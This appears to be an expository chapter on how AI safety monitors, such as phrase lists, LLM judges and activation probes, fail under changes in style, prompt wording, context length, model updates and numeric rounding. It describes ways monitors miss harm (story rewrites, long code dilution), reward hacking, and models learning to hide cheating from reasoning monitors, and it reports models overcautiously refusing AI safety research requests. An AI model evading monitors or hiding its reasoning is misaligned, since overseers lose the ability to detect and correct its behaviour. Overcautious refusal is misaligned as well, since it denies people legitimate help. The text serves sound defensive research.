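Test standards change more slowly than the conditions equipment operates in. The 2026 edition of the military standard contains no new requirements and applies only to programmes that began after its release, so older equipment keeps its original test results. The 2020 edition of the civilian standard removed the upper frequency limit to allow for new radio services, but a product that passed an earlier edition may never have been tested above the old limit.

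Retesting everything after every change would be too expensive, but a good record of the original test makes it easier to decide when to repeat it. The 2026 military standard requires test reports to include photographs of the set-up, with its dimensions and electrical grounding. If the defibrillator's maker had recorded that it tested the machine under a metal roof, whoever fitted the fibreglass roof could have known to retest the machine.

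## AI monitors that read text

An AI monitor that reads text is meant to respond to whether the text would help someone do harm. But it also receives the text's vocabulary, layout and tone, and in some cases a set of instructions. Any of these can act as an unintended input and change how well the monitor works, as a roof or a deck can with an electronic safety device.

### From a passage to a verdict

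The simplest text monitor is a list of phrases. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) used one in *Style Over Substance* as a baseline for judging chatbots' replies to harmful requests. It marks a reply as safe if the reply contains a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry", and as unsafe otherwise. The phrase stands in for harmlessness, much as the load on the landing gear at Warsaw stood in for being on the ground. The monitor would therefore mark a harmless reply, such as a pancake recipe, as unsafe if it contained no refusal.

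A text classifier learns from labelled examples instead. One of the oldest methods, naive Bayes, counts how much more often each word appears in harmful examples than in harmless ones, then multiplies these ratios. Suppose that half the examples are harmful, so the odds start at 1 to 1. "Kill" is 16 times as common in the harmful ones, "child" is 4 times as common, and "process" is 8 times as common in the harmless ones. A programmer asks how to kill a child process, which means stopping a program that another program started. The odds that the request is harmful come to

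1 × 16 × 4 × 1/8 = 8,

or a probability of 8/9, about 89%. A monitor with a threshold of 50% would flag the question. The counts may all be accurate, but the method treats each word as separate evidence, and in this phrase the words have a joint meaning.

Modern classifiers are neural networks that take context into account, so most would probably handle this phrase. But training only adjusts a network until it gives the right labels, so the network can come to rely on any feature that helps it do so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case from a computer game. The designers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. Similarly, if nearly all the stories in a classifier's training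 examples are harmless fiction, it may give a lower score to any text written as a story, and tests on similar examples would not reveal this.

An LLM judge receives written instructions that define harm, along with the request and the reply, and continues the text with a verdict. Most of the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study had to answer yes or no to whether the reply refused and whether it contained useful harmful detail. Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation, receives only the conversation and produces "safe" or "unsafe".

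A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and researchers usually set a model acting as a judge to pick the most probable one. If "no" has a probability of 51% and "yes" 49%, the verdict is no, and a change of tone that moves two points from "no" to "yes" will reverse it. The same shift makes no difference if "no" started at 99%. Surface features should therefore matter most for borderline texts, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show which texts are borderline.

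### The same reply as a list, a news item and a story

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether presentation affects four openly available judges. The study used 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. Another language model rewrote every reply as bullet points, as formal news and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and key information. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that each judge missed, followed by the percentage of harmless replies that it flagged.

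| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 / 22 | 14 / 16 | 24 / 20 | 36 / 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 / 10 | 48 / 10 | 52 / 8 | 70 / 4 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 12 | 4 / 16 | 2 / 18 |
| WildGuard | 2 / 12 | 2 / 10 | 2 / 10 | 12 / 6 |

When the replies were written as stories, three of the four judges missed more harmful replies and flagged fewer harmless ones. The narrative style seems to have made these judges less ready to call anything harmful, as raising the threshold would have done. LLaMA Guard 3 moved slightly in the opposite direction. Bullet points made all four judges more accurate overall, but only by one or two replies in 100.

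WildGuard's accuracy on the stories fell only from 93% to 91%, but the number of harmful replies it missed rose from one to six. A developer who cared mainly about missed harmful replies would overlook much of this change by measuring only accuracy.

Each percentage is based on 50 replies, so 2% is a single reply, and some of the changes could be due to chance. The simplest explanation of WildGuard's result is that five verdicts switched in the same direction, which would happen by chance about one time in 16. HarmBench's result is less likely to be chance, because it missed 12 more harmful replies when they were written as stories. Even if it caught all six that it had originally missed and missed 18 new ones, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about twice in 100.

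Style alone may not have been responsible. A story can bury its instructions in description, which may make them less useful to someone who wants to follow them. Eiras and colleagues had people label the rewritten replies, and their labels matched the original ones in 99% to 100% of cases. That is good evidence that harmful replies stayed harmful, but labeling replies only as harmful or harmless doesn't show whether they became somewhat less useful.

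### How often a judge disagrees with itself

Zhou and colleagues avoided this difficulty by leaving each reply unchanged and adding a fixed passage, which they call a wrapper, before or after it. They tested eight judges on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, using six wrappers for the harmful replies and three for the refusals. One judge was the list of refusal phrases, and two others were GPT-4o-mini with different instructions. The researchers counted flips, meaning verdicts that were right for the bare reply but wrong for the wrapped one.

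A flip doesn't prove that the wrapper had an effect, because a judge can give different verdicts on identical text. Even when a model always picks the most probable word, tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which of two almost equally probable words it picks. The researchers therefore gave most of the judges each bare reply three times. A judge's noise floor is the share of replies on which its three verdicts were not all the same. It ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 4.8% for DeepSeek-Chat. For Llama Guard 4, the researchers could repeat only some of the wrapped replies, which gave a noise floor of 0.3%.

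The noise floor is a strict standard. Let *q* be the chance that the judge gets a particular reply wrong on any one reading. If the readings are independent, the chance that three of them do not all agree is

1 − *q*³ − (1 − *q*)³ = 3*q*(1 − *q*).

If a wrapper has no effect, the chance of a right verdict followed by a wrong one is only *q*(1 − *q*), so the flip rate for a judge that is usually right should be about a third of the noise floor. A rate above the floor is good evidence of an effect, but a rate below it may also reflect a real effect. DeepSeek-Chat's highest flip rate was 3.5%, which is below its floor of 4.8% but about twice the rate expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion from its flips, but the figures don't show that the model is immune.

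For most of the judges, the wrappers changed few verdicts. GPT-4o-mini under its general instructions and Llama Guard 4 were each strongly affected by particular wrappers that had little effect on most of the others. These wrappers added a new claim to the reply, which brings them closer to deliberate deception. Five of the nine wrappers changed only the tone, so they better indicate what could happen by accident. They flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, four to five times the noise floor. The rate was 0.6% or less for every other language model in the study.

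Zhou and colleagues call their results for tone suggestive. The tone-only wrapper with the largest effect moved 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on harmful replies towards "safe" and five towards "unsafe". Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about six times in 100, and the study tried nine wrappers on each judge, which makes such a coincidence more likely.

One of the tone-only wrappers tested whether alarming words cause false alarms. It followed a refusal with a lecture on how dangerous such requests are, including mentions of weapons and violence. Adding the lecture does not make the refusal harmful.

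| Judge | Noise floor (%) | Refusals wrongly flagged because of the lecture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter instructions | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The effect is small, and none of the increases is statistically significant after correcting for the number of wrappers. Qwen-Plus clearly changed in the opposite direction. With the lecture attached, it correctly cleared nine refusals that it had flagged without the lecture, and it flagged no new ones. Similarly, a moralising comment after the harmful replies led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 that it had missed. An irrelevant feature can also push a verdict towards the right answer, and a test that measures only accuracy would count that as an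 improvement.

Tone matters much less than the choice of judge. All eight judges agreed on only 55.5% of the original replies, although the crude phrase list accounts for some of the disagreement. The study is also limited because its language models were mostly small or mid-range versions and about 60% of the replies broke off mid-sentence. Two annotators checked 100 of the flips, confirming 90 as judge errors and tracing the other ten to wrong labels in the original data, but one annotator was an author and the other saw only part of the sample.

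The effects of tone are far smaller than the 24-point rise in Eiras and colleagues' results for HarmBench, but the judges and the changes to the text were different. A wrapper leaves every word of a harmful reply in place for the judge to detect, while a rewrite replaces most of them. People often reword things, so the rewritten replies are probably closer to what a monitor receives in practice, even though the rewriting experiment is less tightly controlled.

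### The wording of the judge's own instructions

The wording of its instructions also affects an LLM judge's verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 12 defined harm as specific, usable information that enables the harmful act. They differed in whether the judge had to assess a reply claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether it had the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three versions that differed only in phrasing.

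The judge applied all 12 sets of instructions to replies from six models to 400 harmful requests. It rated 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful with one set and 37.5% with another. Most of this difference came from phrasing, which alone shifted the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. For example, DeepSeek V3's rate was 21.1% when the instructions began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% when they began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

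Zhang didn't measure random variation, but it is unlikely to explain shifts this large. A 20-point shift is about 80 of the 400 replies, while DeepSeek-Chat, the least consistent judge in Zhou and colleagues' study, gave inconsistent judgments on fewer than one reply in 20.

Nearly all the instability came from requests involving copyright. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the set, so they could move the overall rate by about 10 points, compared with less than 3 for all the other categories together. This is probably because it is debatable whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful, and a definition based on "actionable" information doesn't settle the question.

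This is only partly reassuring about more serious dangers. For chemical and biological requests, the rate varied by just 4.3 percentage points, but that is large relative to its average of 5.5%. A rate that rose from 3.5% to 7.8%, for example, would more than double, and a monitor could then raise twice as many alarms on the same traffic.

Zhang compared the versions only with one another, not with human judgements, so the results can't show which wording is best. A high rate might mean that the judge is catching more harm or that it is raising more false alarms. About 4.6% of the judge's answers were unusable because they didn't follow the required format. A working monitor needs a rule for such answers, because blocking the text risks a false alarm and letting it through risks missing a danger.

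Text meant for another model can also reach a monitor. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of a monitor for reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of the test cases. It missed one because the task's instructions described that particular behaviour as permissible. Developers sometimes include such a permission so that a model that learns a shortcut does not treat it as a licence for other misbehaviour. The permission was meant for the model in training, but it affected the monitor like an inhibit input triggered by accident.

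### Harmless text that sets off an alarm

In late 2024, typing the name "David Mayer" into ChatGPT produced an error message and ended the conversation. 404 Media reported that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect anywhere in a prompt. Willison (2024) lists three more: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

The error evidently came from a filter outside the language model. Willison notes that the problem affected only the consumer apps, not the interface through which programmers use OpenAI's models. According to 404 Media, the error also appeared when a user spelled the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it. That prompt didn't contain the name in its normal form, so the filter was probably checking replies as well.

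OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, as quoted in *ChatGPT down worldwide, in time for Apple Intelligence upgrade* (2024). It soon fixed the problem for that name, but several of the others still caused the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Willison writes that many of the names belong to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled such a dispute with OpenAI. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* disputed the Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards's claim to know why the names were on the list. In a comment on the article, Edwards traces the filter to April 2023, after Hood's settlement.

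If the filter was meant to prevent false statements about particular people, it used a string of letters as a stand-in for each person. Many people share a name, so a customer who pasted in an email from a plumber called Brian Hood would also have lost the conversation. Because this kind of filter fails every time the name appears, users were able to work out the cause within days. A learned feature that raised the false-positive rate by two percentage points would be much harder to notice from outside.

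Even without a separate monitor, a model can refuse harmless requests because they have certain features. Anthropic found that its models had become more likely to refuse requests for help with AI safety research. The cause was an imbalance between sets of training examples about the safe behaviour of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), which had taught the models to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Anthropic's researchers first showed that these features caused refusals, then corrected the imbalance without adding any examples of safety research. Training the models directly on safety research requests might have stopped those refusals but left the same features causing refusals elsewhere.

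False alarms are likely to affect people whose legitimate work resembles the danger most, and the overall false-positive rate can hide this. Suppose a monitor checks a million harmless messages a day, 5,000 of them from virologists and security researchers. It wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary messages but 20% of the specialists' messages, because theirs contain the same terms as dangerous ones. That makes 995 false alarms for ordinary users and 1,000 for the specialists. The overall rate is only 0.2%, but the specialists receive about half of the false alarms while sending 0.5% of the messages. A developer can check for this problem by measuring the rate separately for each field of work.

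### Reasoning text that training graders could see

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and a monitor can check this text for signs of planned misbehaviour. OpenAI gave such a monitor the reasoning, actions and final outputs of a model doing programming tasks. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests meant to check the model's code. The reasoning is a proxy for what the model will do and why, and how useful it is depends on how the developer trained the model.

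In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning text away from its graders, but it reports that a technical error exposed the text in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error was confined to computer use, office tasks and some science and mathematics tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases at the company. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning text.)

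Showing a model's reasoning to the grader during training can weaken a monitor that reads it, because the model then has a reason to change what it writes without changing what it does. Suppose a model sometimes writes that it will cheat on a test and then cheats. If the grader sees only the result, the reasoning doesn't affect the score. If the grader also sees the reasoning and marks the attempt down, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. Training reinforces whichever works. If the model learns to stop mentioning it, a monitor that looks for stated intentions will find nothing, although the cheating continues. The Decoder reports an OpenAI study in which suppressing such thoughts had a similar effect. This can happen even though the monitor is unchanged and the people who exposed the reasoning by mistake did not mean to hide anything.

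It is uncertain whether this happened to any of the affected models. Anthropic does not know if the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, and it doesn't generally regard reasoning text as a reliable way to detect harmful intentions. OpenAI found a similar error of its own. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts. OpenAI concluded that substantial damage was unlikely, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores and a general measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant.

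Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but points out that both measurements could miss a narrow effect. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only then, the model might learn to stop mentioning it without changing the rest of its reasoning. The review guesses that there is perhaps a 3% chance that training suppressed such statements.

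Redwood Research thinks inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed Anthropic's larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random 100 include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same inspection would have missed one of the earlier errors at least 99 times in 100, because that error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. A more sensitive check is to change only the reasoning text in many episodes and see whether the score changes. This tests the suspected source directly, as switching the searchlights back on did at Cape Kennedy.

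## AI monitors that read a model's internal activations

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can only detect what the model writes down. An activation probe uses the model's internal numbers, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. But those numbers also change for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the length of the conversation, an update to the model, or how a chip rounds numbers.

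### A weighted sum and a threshold

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, known as its activations. In Mistral 7B, a small openly available model, the list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*,

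where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The monitor raises an alarm if the score *s* reaches the threshold *T*.

Suppose there are only three activations, the weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, *b* is −1 and *T* is 1. A prompt with activations of 3, 1 and 2 scores 2.4 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.5, so the alarm sounds. The simplest probes score a whole prompt by averaging over all its tokens.

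Training on labelled examples adjusts a probe's weights until harmful prompts tend to score high and harmless ones low. Like a text classifier, the probe can therefore come to rely on anything that often accompanied harm in those examples.

### Why developers want probes

The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra compute. The model has to compute its activations anyway, and a probe adds only one multiplication per activation, or 8,192 per token for a model with that many activations. An LLM judge with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications for the same token, about a million times as many. A probe can also score a prompt before the reply begins, so the developer can block the reply.

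In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how much this saving reduces accuracy. Their probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the training examples. The researchers tested the probes on six other collections of text: chatbot conversations, requests involving software tools, medical records, dialogues between doctors and patients, texts about mental health, and prompts written to test chatbots in several languages.

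The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes text scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes did about as well as medium-sized LLM judges.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes texts, compared with 55% for the best LLM judge. These figures may be too high, because GPT-4o labelled the test texts and the researchers discarded those it found ambiguous. They concluded that a probe isn't accurate enough to act alone where a false alarm affects users. It makes more sense as a first filter that uses little compute and passes uncertain cases to an LLM judge.

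Single words could also mislead the probe. It classed a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". In the example with three activations, a harmless prompt with values of 1, 1 and 2 scores −0.1. If one word raises the first value to 2.5, the score becomes 1.1 and the alarm sounds. Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes had the opposite effect, making the probe less reliable in conversations that really were high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues had filtered out training examples that depended too heavily on such words, but this evidently helped only in part.

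### A harmful request among a million tokens

Probes trained on short prompts can fail badly on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts with the request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. A similar set of harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

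A probe that averages its scores over all tokens misses such requests because the code lowers the average. Suppose the alarm sounds when the average is above 0, each of the request's 50 tokens scores 4, and each token of code scores −1. With 100 tokens of code, the average is 0.67 and the alarm sounds. With 900,000 tokens of code, the average is about −1, so the alarm doesn't sound.

An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens it learned to treat as informative during training, but a long enough input still dilutes them. If ten tokens each have 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, they account for 98% of the weighted average among 500 ordinary tokens, but only 3% among 900,000.

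Using the highest token score instead of the average prevents dilution but causes false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one in a million chance of scoring too high, a 500-token prompt sets off the alarm one time in 2,000, and a 900,000-token prompt sets it off 59% of the time.

The researchers selected a compromise design for further tests. It averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of one odd token and prevents the rest of the text from diluting the request.

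| Probe design | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the sliding window but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 6.1% of the long attacks and flagged 0.7% of the long harmless prompts. The sliding-window probe was roughly as good and used a tiny fraction of the compute.

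The sliding-window probe still missed 26% of attacks that emerged gradually over several turns of a conversation, about twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. It also missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as stories. It flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. No design was best on every kind of input, and many of the differences between the leading designs were within the margin of error.

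Google has since used the findings in probes that monitor the public versions of Gemini. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, using a probe and passing only the 8% of prompts with the least certain results to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either one alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### Probes left behind by an update

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, but developers often change a model after release. They may compress it by storing its weights with fewer digits, which lowers the cost of running it, or fine-tune it by training it further on new examples. If nobody retrains the probe, its test results may no longer apply, much as an immunity test's results may not apply after the equipment's surroundings change.

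Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, applied 12 kinds of update to the models, and measured how well the unchanged probes still worked. After compression, a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05, which Duan counted as a big drop, in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Fine-tuning also pushed AUROC below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable, in about 14% of cases, while compression never did.

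The effect also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of cases and probes for harmful requests in 36%. The most stable probes, which distinguished dangerous prompts from similar but harmless ones, had a big drop in only 8%. Duan suggests that the personal information probes did worst partly because some of the fine-tuning trained the models to handle such information differently.

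Fine-tuning seems to move the relevant information rather than erase it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the cases, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. A change in the direction of the activations could explain the original probes' losses. The sum *w*·*h* equals the length of *w* times the length of *h* times the cosine of the angle between them. If fine-tuning turns the activations 60 degrees away from the probe's weights, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.5 and the sum halves, even if the activations are as large as before. Compression is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, which would explain why it disturbs the activations much less.

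This suggests a repair that needs no new labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model, calculated a transformation that approximately recovered the old activations from the new ones, and applied the original probe to the result. The repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was fairly lenient (recovering half the lost AUROC counted as success) and both models were small.

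### How a small shift moves the error rates

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a threshold still gives the intended false-positive rate. If an update adds 10 to every score, AUROC stays the same, but many harmless prompts may now score above the threshold.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The false-positive rate is then

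1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. For a rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises all the harmless scores by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 above the new mean, and the rate rises to about 3.4%. A monitor that checks a million harmless messages a day would flag 34,000 of them instead of 10,000.

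Detection can change in the same way. Suppose the dangerous prompts' scores have the same spread as the harmless ones' and an average 3.5 standard deviations higher. The threshold is about 1.17 standard deviations below the dangerous prompts' average, so the monitor catches 88% of them. If an update lowers their scores by half a standard deviation, the monitor catches only 75% and misses about twice as many as before. The AUROC falls only from 0.993 to 0.983, far less than the 0.05 that Duan counted as a big drop. If the update also lowers the harmless scores by the same amount, detection still drops to 75%, but the AUROC doesn't change.

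A wider spread also matters. If σ grows by 20% while the mean stays the same, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2.6%.

### Thresholds after 16 real updates

Shire and Kim (2026) measured such shifts in 16 public updates to open models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained each probe to detect harmful prompts in the old version, set its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate, and then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new version.

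The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral's base model, which only continues text, became a chat assistant. The AUROC fell by just 0.006. By the formula above, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations in the scores of harmless inputs would be enough to cause that increase in false positives. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, so the update had much the same effect as lowering the threshold. At one layer, the probe flagged 48% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 5%.

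A later update to Mistral's chat assistant had the opposite effect. Detection fell from 74% to 37%, and the false-positive rate fell to roughly a twentieth. The AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. Users would probably not notice the change, as with a silenced smoke alarm.

It is less clear how common such changes are. One set of nine tests mostly covered updates that turned a base model into a chat assistant, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the tests. A second set of nine covered updates after which the model was a chat assistant or close to one. There, the rate at least doubled in two tests and at least halved in one. The researchers also changed the prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference. In the first set, they gave the chat assistants plain text without the usual markers of who is speaking, which is not how a developer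 would normally run them. Shire and Kim call these counts descriptive. All the models were fairly small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

When scores rise, a stricter threshold makes the false-positive rate grow by a larger factor. For a target rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and a rise of half a standard deviation multiplies the rate by 2.5, compared with 3.4 for a 1% target. The rate at least doubled in ten tests with a 1% target, but in five of those it less than doubled with a 5% target.

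Training a model to be safer can also make its monitoring probe flag more harmless prompts. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model briefly on examples of safe behaviour and, separately, on general instructions. At the worst-affected layer, the safety training raised the probe's false-positive rate to 21 times its target, while the general training raised it to 1.6 times. They suggest that safety training moves the activations of harmless prompts towards the region the probe classifies as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

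### Checking the threshold on trusted harmless prompts

A developer can detect most of these shifts by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the threshold and running them through the updated model. The simplest check is to count how many now score above the threshold. Shire and Kim also tried estimating that share from the mean and standard deviation of the scores, assuming a normal distribution. This estimate uses all 1,000 stored prompts, while the count depends on the ten or so with the highest scores. Even without an update, a fresh sample of 1,000 would typically have from 4 to 16 prompts above a threshold set to flag 1%.

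These checks were compared with a ranking check, which looks for a large fall in AUROC, and a general drift check, which uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect any change in the distribution of the scores. The comparison covered 156 combinations of an update and a layer. A combination counted as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged (%) | Undamaged cases cleared (%) |
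|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1.9 | 100 |
| General drift | 96.6 | 54.3 |
| Count of harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6 | 88.6 |
| Rate estimated from their mean and spread | 91.8 | 89.8 |

The ranking check missed almost all the damage. The drift check caught slightly more than the two checks based on the false-positive rate, but it raised an alarm in nearly half of the undamaged cases. Scores often change without moving many prompts across the threshold, so a developer who relied on the drift check would often investigate when there was no damage.

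Once the developer knows that the rate has moved, they can use the same prompts to set a new threshold. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target, so a 1% target gave between 0.98% and 1.02%. Duan's repair was less reliable at restoring the rate. One version kept the AUROC high but left the false-positive rate well off target in every test.

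Resetting a monitor's threshold after a model update doesn't necessarily restore detection. After the Mistral base model became a chat assistant, the monitor flagged more of everything, and this alone raised detection from 40% to 79%. Resetting the threshold brought detection down to 35%.

Checks that use only harmless prompts can't detect a problem that affects only dangerous ones. In the example where detection fell from 88% to 75%, the scores on harmless prompts might not have changed, in which case all three checks would have missed the drop. Detecting it requires a stored set of prompts known to be dangerous. The stored harmless prompts also need to resemble the monitor's real traffic, because a threshold that suits short questions may give a different false-alarm rate on long documents.

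### Rounding, hardware and other people's messages

Even if nobody changes the model or the prompt, the activations can vary slightly because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Bfloat16, a format common in AI, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves 256. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

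The order in which a chip adds numbers affects the result, and that order can depend on things unrelated to the prompt. To save time, a chip processes several users' requests in a batch and splits long sums into parts. How it splits them can depend on the type of chip and the size of the batch, so a user's message may produce slightly different activations when the service is busy.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether this changes a probe's verdicts. The study used three open models, batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts, and three number formats (bfloat16, float16 and float32). Compared with bfloat16, float16 has three more binary digits of precision and float32 has 16 more. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

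Verdicts from probes that read the prompt were very stable. Changing the batch size typically altered the activations by 0.5% to 1.3% in bfloat16, depending on the model, and by about an eighth as much in float16. Across all the changes of batch size and format, only 0.076% of these verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. In float32, changing the batch size alone changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons. These comparisons reused the same 1,870 texts, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be.

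When the probe instead read text that the model was generating, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs by the 20th token, mainly because rounding differences had led the model to generate different text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first token in 2.1% of cases and the 20th in 25%. About 0.15% of verdicts changed when the text stayed the same, compared with 12.9% when it differed.

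If the model writes different text, the probe may correctly give a different result, but this makes the monitor's behaviour hard to reproduce. An investigator who repeats a conversation to find out why an alarm sounded may get a different reply and no alarm. Khatri recommends making the model's calculations independent of batch size, or running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe.

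As with the text monitors, most of the change did not show up in accuracy. At the 20th token, 2.8% of the verdicts changed between runs, but accuracy typically differed by only 0.31 percentage points. This is because changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out, with 6,671 one way and 6,813 the other.

Spam and film reviews are easier to classify than dangerous requests, and commercial services often use larger batches. A safety probe with a strict threshold could be more sensitive to rounding. But Shire and Kim found similar stability in probes for harmful prompts when they ran one Mistral model on two types of Nvidia chip. The activations differed at 16 of the 17 layers compared, yet the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value, for example from 1% to 1.003%. Rounding slightly raises some scores and lowers others, whereas an update can shift most of them in the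 same direction.

The wrong number format can still disable a probe completely. One of Khatri's models produced activations above 65,504, the largest value float16 can hold. Most of the stored results became "not a number", the code for an undefined value. An alarm that goes off only when the score reaches the threshold would stay silent, because computers treat any such comparison with "not a number" as false. In this case the model's output was meaningless too, so the failure would have been obvious. A safer program would treat an undefined score as a fault and block the request.

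## Testing AI monitors, and how far the comparison with engineered systems holds

A probe with an undefined score raises no alarm, much as a magnet can stop an implanted defibrillator from delivering shocks. But the methods engineers use to find such failures may not work on AI monitors, which differ in important ways from systems such as fire panels.

### Where the two are alike

Engineered safety systems and AI monitors both detect danger indirectly. A missile-warning radar measures echoes, and a text classifier responds to patterns of words. Both also receive a wider range of inputs in use than any test can include. An electromagnetic immunity test covers a limited range of frequencies, and a few hundred sample texts cover an even smaller share of what people might write.

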